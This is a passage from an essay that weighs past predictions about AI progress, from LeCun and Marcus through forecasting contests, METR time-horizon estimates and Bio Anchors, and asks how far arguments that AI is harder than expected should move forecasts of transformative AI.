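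Finally, AI may lack something essential. LeCun thinks it needs a world model, an internal simulation of how things behave, which he believes text alone can't provide. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said it lacks continual learning. He argued that a new employee gets better over months by learning from mistakes, whereas a language model begins each session with the same parameters. He expected AI to learn on the job as easily as a person by about 2032.

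### LeCun's table

LeCun made an unusually testable claim in a podcast interview in January 2022. He said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because this is so obvious that no text explains it. By spring 2023, OpenAI's models correctly answered questions about this example and variations on it.

Bar-Hillel had made the same mistake about the word "pen" in 1960. Both men underestimated how much a program can learn from text that leaves obvious facts unstated. LeCun's broader claim may still hold for robots, which have to predict exactly how an object will slide.

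### Marcus's wall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) that scaling might already be approaching diminishing returns, because larger models predicted words better but were making little progress on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He recommended hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

Marcus was wrong about the timing. OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. A year after the article, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI has published little about how it built GPT-4, but most of the gain seems to have come from the approach Marcus doubted, training a larger network on more text.

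The reasons given for these predictions have held up better than the predictions themselves. Language models still state falsehoods with confidence, and some later progress came from hybrid systems. For example, models now write and run programs to check their calculations. In 2024 DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that paired neural networks with formal proof, much as AlphaGo had paired them with search. But the models that reached gold standard a year later wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

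Marcus did better with a forecast that had a deadline. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring several models at about GPT-4's level, no massive advance and no robust solution to hallucination, meaning output that contains made-up facts. Several companies did catch up with GPT-4, hallucination continued, and GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025. Whether 2024 brought a massive advance depends on how one judges o1, a model OpenAI released that September.

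### Did pretraining slow down?

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading companies were gaining less than they had hoped from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was a modest improvement at a much higher price, so the reports were right about that model.

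By then the fastest progress was coming from reinforcement learning. The model writes out long attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The trained model also does better when it reasons longer before answering. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1, which was trained this way, solved 74%.

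Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 onward as in the two years before. In a separate analysis of four measures, it finds that three fit a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before, while the fourth shows no acceleration.

Anyone who read the reports of November 2024 as a sign that AI was about to stall got the timing wrong. The obstacle was real, but reinforcement learning provided a way around it. Reinforcement learning was also a form of scaling, if scaling includes the computation used to run a model as well as to train it. Before 2024, however, most people who argued about scaling meant pretraining, so promoters who now say they meant longer reasoning all along are changing their original claim.

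Pretraining kept improving. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training, and said he saw no sign of progress stalling. Vinyals was promoting a product, but the model did lead many benchmarks.

### Sutskever and the researchers

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped start the era of scaling, told a conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He compared data to fossil fuel, because there is only one internet. He listed AI agents, synthetic data (text that models write for training) and more computation when a model answers as possible next steps. Two years later, agents and longer reasoning are central to the best systems. Sutskever gave no date for the end of pretraining, so his timing can't be judged, but he predicted the ways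 around the data limit better than most critics did.

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". In his view, models generalise much worse than people, and a hundred times more scale would improve them but not transform everything. He thought an AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. It is too early to judge that forecast, because its range begins in 2030.

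In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is good evidence that researchers doubted scaling, but it is almost impossible to score as a prediction. The question set no deadline, and respondents could disagree about what counts as general intelligence and whether reinforcement learning on long reasoning was already a "current approach". Someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect AI to do most office work by 2030.

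### What forecasting contests found

Forecasting contests avoid these problems because the organisers fix the question in advance. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of problems from American high-school competitions. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, predicted when an AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad. In 2016 and again in 2022, AI Impacts surveyed hundreds of machine learning researchers about other milestones, and Alexander scored their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023.

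| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 13% | 50% |
| Best MMLU score, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 57% | 68% |
| Olympiad gold | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | 2025 |
| Olympiad gold | XPT AI experts, 2022 | 2030 | 2025 |
| Theorems fit for top journals | Researchers, 2016 | 2066 | By 2026 |
| Theorems fit for top journals | Researchers, 2022 | 2037 | By 2026 |
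| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | Researchers, 2016 | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | Researchers, 2016 | 2021 | Not by 2023 |

The XPT superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI also reached research mathematics sooner than either survey suggested. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. AI systems have since solved much more famous problems.

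The MATH result shows how someone can be right about an obstacle and still be surprised by how soon it is overcome. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the 2021 paper that introduced the test, reported that scores were rising very slowly with model size. If that continued, according to the paper, substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just scale. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, indeed solved only about 9% of the problems. Google then trained the model further on scientific and mathematical text and had it write out its steps, and the new version, Minerva, solved 34%. When Minerva answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer, the score rose to 50%. Google reported Minerva's results little more than a year after the MATH paper appeared.

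Steinhardt recalls that his own 2021 forecast for MATH was even lower than the Hypermind forecasters'. In mid-2022 he made new forecasts for July 2023, and the actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He was no longer consistently underestimating progress, though two results are too few to establish much more.

Participants in the XPT also underestimated spending on AI training. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. They had in effect predicted that spending would stall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending had reached the bottom of their range seven years early.

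### Where AI was late

Researchers in the 2016 survey predicted milestones too early about as often as too late. Alexander counts six of each. Progress was slower than they had expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

The 2022 survey looks much more pessimistic. Nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence intervals. But Alexander scored the forecasts in 2023, and their dates were all 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet have been late. The count therefore exaggerates the bias. The individual misses were still serious, since researchers expected five tasks to take four to ten years and ChatGPT could do them three months later.

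Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, so the expected wait shrank by only three years. Alexander suspects that many respondents simply chose a waiting time that sounded reasonable for a hard problem.

The heads of AI companies have also missed their predicted dates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September that may have been true of many teams at Anthropic, but it was far from true of programmers in general. If he meant the whole industry, his date was too early.

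### Is progress speeding up?

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to examine whether AI is accelerating its own development. They studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

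*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much it supports the conclusion.

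The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. If Anthropic was late to the same method, the speed-up happened once at each company and is weak evidence of AI building AI. This explanation fits the lower figure for all developers. In its assessment, METR also acknowledges that other causes probably mattered in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI.

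Some well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved. A month later, in an interview reported in DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), the laboratory's new head credited Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. Both statements can be true if AI helps with many steps but the slowest ones still depend on people or computing power. The October report is the better evidence,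 because it is a formal assessment and the interview came while Google was trying to show that it had caught up.

Even if Google's finding holds for every company, it gives sceptics little support. A laboratory can keep progressing at its old rate without accelerating, whereas a scaling stall would mean that useful gains had stopped or become unaffordable.

### How long a task can AI finish?

If LeCun is right that mistakes accumulate, AI models should do badly on long tasks. METR tests this by estimating a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic released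 Claude Opus 4.6 a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2026, and METR estimates its horizon at about 12 hours. At the earlier rate of doubling, that increase would have taken more than two years.

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is much shorter, at about 1 hour 10 minutes. If the model were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, its 80% horizon would be nearly 4 hours, which is 32% (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)) of its 50% horizon. Accumulating mistakes therefore can't explain all of its failures. It must fail some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length.

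These estimates are very rough. METR (2026) timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. For one model, the top of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

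Benchmarks also favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times that inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

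Part of this gap probably comes from the comparison itself. Naam addresses the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, that the extrapolation may use the wrong index, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. People also give agents harder work as the agents get better. But these objections would have to account for a more than hundredfold gap.

OpenAI's own reports show how much results depend on the task. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its year-old goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it reported that its agents, without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026),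 in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models.

The horizon inside OpenAI lengthened between June and October, though far more slowly than extrapolated. The models have kept improving, but if Naam's figures are roughly right, forecasters who rely on benchmarks expect reliable AI researchers too soon.

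## How far should this history move a forecast of transformative AI?

How much a harder-than-expected argument should change an existing forecast for transformative AI depends on the likelihood ratio. Here, that ratio is how much more often people make such arguments about technologies that come slowly than about technologies that come quickly.

Critics have argued that a technology would be harder than expected both when it arrived slowly and when it arrived quickly. They said that fusion power would be late, but also that reading the genome would take far too long and that computers might need a century to win at Go. If, hypothetically, someone makes such an argument in 90% of slow cases and 75% of fast ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2. A forecaster who began with even odds that AI would come slowly should put the chance at 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, after hearing the argument.

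A specific argument can move a forecast more. Suppose that in 60% of slow cases, but only 20% of fast ones, critics name an obstacle that seems unavoidable and that engineers seem unlikely to overcome soon. An argument of this kind would then be three times as common in slow cases, so it would raise the probability of slow development from 50% to 75%.

| Chance of slow arrival before hearing the argument | After a general argument (ratio 1.2) | After a specific argument (ratio 3) |
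|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 43% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 80% | 83% | 92% |

These numbers are invented, and we can't estimate real ones from five famous cases. But the example shows how much the forecast depends on the starting estimate. A forecaster who starts with a 20% chance of a slow arrival and then hears the specific argument still thinks a slow arrival less likely than one who starts at 50% and never hears the argument.

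Ten critics who all say that developers will run out of text have supplied roughly one piece of evidence, so a forecaster should not multiply by 3 ten times. Nor should the forecaster count an obstacle that the original forecast already allowed for. Companies and scientists confidently promised to sequence the human genome, which they did on time, and to deliver fusion and self-driving cars, which they did not, so a chief executive's announcement that transformative AI is near should also move a forecast very little.

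A forecaster can take a starting estimate from a very broad reference class. A report summarised on the blog Cold Takes did this and put the probability of transformative AI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The report stressed that the history of AI is short and that investment is growing fast. It predates ChatGPT, and using its numbers unchanged today would ignore most of the evidence.

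### Which past case does AI resemble?

No single case fits, because transformative AI would have to do many kinds of work.

Mathematics and programming are most like Go, because a computer can check a formal proof or test code within seconds, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems and learn from each result. Progress in these fields has already surprised sceptics, and the record of Go suggests that they should expect more surprises. Much professional programming is less like Go, since a test can't show whether a program is what the customer needed.

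Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, contrast games with driving in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because companies could not safely let cars that still drove badly learn on millions of streets.

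Physical work has the same problem, and robot hardware may be a further obstacle. In a forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a co-author pointed out that plenty of people would operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly any company employs them. If a human mind can't make a robot worth using, a better artificial mind may not be enough either. A critic replied that a sufficiently capable AI could manage with worse hardware. That is possible, but the lack of remote operators is still good evidence that software was not the only thing limiting robots in 2023.

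Medicine and much of science look more like genomics. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to find out whether it helped patients. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies will not, and should not, let experiments on people expand as quickly as computing power. AlphaFold got around such a limit by learning from existing laboratory measurements, so the delay should be shorter wherever good data exist.

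Self-driving is again the best guide for jobs where rare errors are costly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Prospect magazine reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models and employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Radiologists do more than read scans, and someone still has to catch the errors of a tool that is usually right. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others have proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged accuracy. An agent is much easier to use safely if it fails on the same 5% of tasks every time than if its failures are unpredictable.

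A forecaster can therefore expect AI to master mathematics quickly but take decades to master nursing or plumbing. How soon AI becomes transformative depends partly on how much the economy can change while such jobs still need people.

### Can AI remove its own obstacles?

An important difference between AI and all five cases is that AI can help with the research that improves it. A fusion machine cannot design a better fusion machine. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself, but people invented the training method.

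The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) bases its main argument on this difference. The group expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. AI companies face few regulations and already use their own latest models, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay this loop. Once the companies had AI far more capable than people, they could use it to deal with other obstacles, for example by designing robots or helping officials reduce bureaucracy.

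Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits on AI lie outside the systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also doubt that such self-improvement is close, because AI researchers have tended to crowd around popular ideas and may be unusually bad at finding new ones.

The remaining obstacles matter because they can limit overall progress even when AI speeds up other steps. Finding a gene instantly, for example, would barely shorten a drug project. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments and AI makes the other half ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. However, a better researcher may also need fewer experiments, which would increase the speedup.

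METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is early evidence of self-improvement at one company. Google found no such speed-up in its own work. The possibility of self-improvement is the best reason to give the five cases less weight when forecasting AI's abilities, but it is a weaker reason to ignore them when forecasting drug trials or the construction of power stations.

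### Ten steps to less than 1%

Some forecasters have used judgments of difficulty to estimate a date or a probability. For example, in 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that would all have to happen for AI to do nearly all human work at human cost or less by 2043, and estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
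| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not cause too much delay | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI itself do not cause too much delay | 90% |
| Wars do not cause too much delay | 70% |
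| Pandemics do not cause too much delay | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not cause too much delay | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The low estimate comes mostly from the five technical steps, which alone multiply to about 1%. Modest changes to the ten probabilities, whose geometric mean is 58%, would also change the result a lot. If every step had an 80% chance, the product would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%.

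The main objection is that many of the steps are quantities, and more of one can make up for less of another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and better AI can use clumsier robots. The critic in the forum discussion compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. If the quantities are independent and symmetrical, all five are above average only one time in 32, but the sum is above average half the time.

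Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated part of this criticism. Their probabilities are conditional, so they had already raised the later ones to reflect the progress that earlier successes would bring. The critic replied that this does not solve the problem, because AI could miss one target and still be transformative if it did much better on another. That reply seems right for the technical steps. It matters less for wars and pandemics, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already assume that most such events would not delay AI beyond 2043.

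In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticizes forecasts of this kind more generally. He argues that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, because they find it hard to imagine how different the world would look if the early steps had succeeded, forget alternative routes, and avoid giving probabilities close to 100%. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving each a 50% chance. After Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

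Multiplying conditional probabilities is a valid method if every step is necessary and the probabilities are good. One surprising election does not discredit it, and a participant in a large forecasting tournament, quoted in the replies to Yudkowsky, recalled that the best forecasters used it all the time. But with ten steps, small errors in the same direction compound into a very large one.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that bringing down the cost of running AI was the least likely step. They estimated that an AGI would have cost about $1 million an hour to run at 2023 prices, so the cost would have to fall about 40,000-fold. Their estimate depends on how much computation a neuron does, which nobody knows. The critic pointed out that, by the same reckoning, matching the brain's visual system should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet programs already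 did as well as people on some visual tasks.

Later figures for AI agents are far lower. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord divided the cost of running a model on a software task by the time a person would need for the same task. At their cheapest, models cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human-equivalent work, compared with about $120 for an engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour near the limit of its ability. Ord concluded that hourly costs might be rising with task length, in which case AI would be able to do long tasks well before it was economical to use it for them.

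Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high. The method also exaggerates costs near a model's limit, because it divides a budget large enough for the longest tasks by the length of a shorter one. In METR's data, successful attempts at tasks near a model's limit typically cost around 3% of what a person would. Cost therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, at least for software tasks that models can already do. Their estimate, though, concerned an AI able to learn almost any job, which does not exist yet.

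We won't know whether the forecast was right until 2043, unless such an AI arrives first. Even if it proves correct, AI may have transformed the economy by then, because doing nearly all human work cheaply is a much higher standard. In the discussion, the forecast's authors said they would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as people, or for AI that more than doubled the world's output. They and their critic agreed that they differed most on how fast AI would improve itself.

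### What Bio Anchors got wrong

In her *Biological Anchors* report (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computation might be needed to train a transformative model, then asked when developers would be able to afford that much. She did not treat the brain's complexity as a reason for delay.

The estimate combined several guesses, or anchors. Some were based on the computation a human brain does, with different assumptions about the length of the tasks the model would have to learn. Another was based on the total computation done by animals' brains over evolution. Cotra took a weighted average, projected the growth of spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms, and got a median date in the early 2050s.

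Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He found that Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She had not accounted for developers training each model for longer. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, the gain in what developers can achieve with the same computation. She expected it to be about 30% a year, and it was about 200%.

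Together these errors led the model to underestimate growth in effective computation, which counts both the extra computing power and the better algorithms. The model assumed 3.6-fold growth a year, but the actual rate was 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the required increase as about a trillionfold. Starting from 2020, that would take until about 2042 at a constant 3.6-fold a year, or until about 2032 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because she expected growth in spending to slow down. When John Crox put the measured rates into an updated version of the model in 2025, its median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

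The mistake about algorithms came partly from a harder-than-expected argument. Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of almost 70% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on that narrow test, while a transformative model might require progress on several separate problems. Her concern was reasonable, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made most of the simple gains.

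Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed the weakness early and warned that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. The strange-looking anchors mattered little, though. Alexander thinks the most plausible one was near the average, so using it alone would hardly have changed the date.

Alexander's review shows that one of the model's main inputs was badly wrong, but it is too early to conclude that its forecast of the 2050s was about twenty years too late, as he claims. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the forecast can only be compared with newer ones. Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI progress is very fast.

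### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason to expect transformative AI to arrive late. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, deciding to use them, and gradually spreading that use through society. Each stage has its own delays, so they expect the economic effects to take decades.

Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who just installed electric motors gained little. The large gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

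Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. One tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had spotted the problem first.

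They also argue that headlines exaggerate how widely people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has since grown, but still gradually. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%.

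The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not cautious institutions, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis detector, but in a study the group cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking their employers. Electric motors needed new factories, whereas a lawyer can consult an AI much as they would a paralegal. The group also suggests judging AI's importance by how much people pay for it. By that measure it is spreading quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

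These figures are compatible with the surveys. Surveys of whether companies use AI count a firm that buys one subscription the same as a firm that hands most of its programming to agents, so heavy use by a minority can grow very quickly while the number of users rises slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about reorganisation, and a doctor can ask ChatGPT for a second opinion without any change to how the hospital is organised. So far the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy as a whole and the AI Futures Project on the keenest users. Which matters more depends on whether AI companies, which are among the keenest users, can speed up their own research enough to change the rest of the economy.

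### A stall or a delay?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* does not predict that scaling will stall, and they called it strange that interest in the essay jumped after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. How impressive a new model is should not change anyone's confidence in their view.

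The economy could be transformed in the same year whether AI progress stalls or companies are slow to adopt AI. Suppose AI becomes capable enough in 2032 and companies take another 15 years to reorganise around it, so the economy is transformed in 2047. The date would be the same if scaling stalled, researchers needed until 2042 to find a new method, and companies then took five years to adopt it. A sceptic who had said "not before 2045" because of the limits of scaling would be right about the timing in both cases, but right about the reason only in the second.

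In a delay, unlike in a stall, models would keep improving while productivity and profits lagged. The figures for 2026 look more like a delay.

The five cases are better evidence about stalls than about delays, because most of their history concerns whether engineers could make something work at all. Exceptions include gene therapy for haemophilia, which worked but sold poorly, and Waymo, which took years to spread from one city to a dozen after its first driverless rides. Electricity and computers are a better reference class than Go or fusion for the speed of adoption. Their history suggests adding years between a capable AI and a transformed economy, but it is no guide to how many if AI does part of the reorganising.
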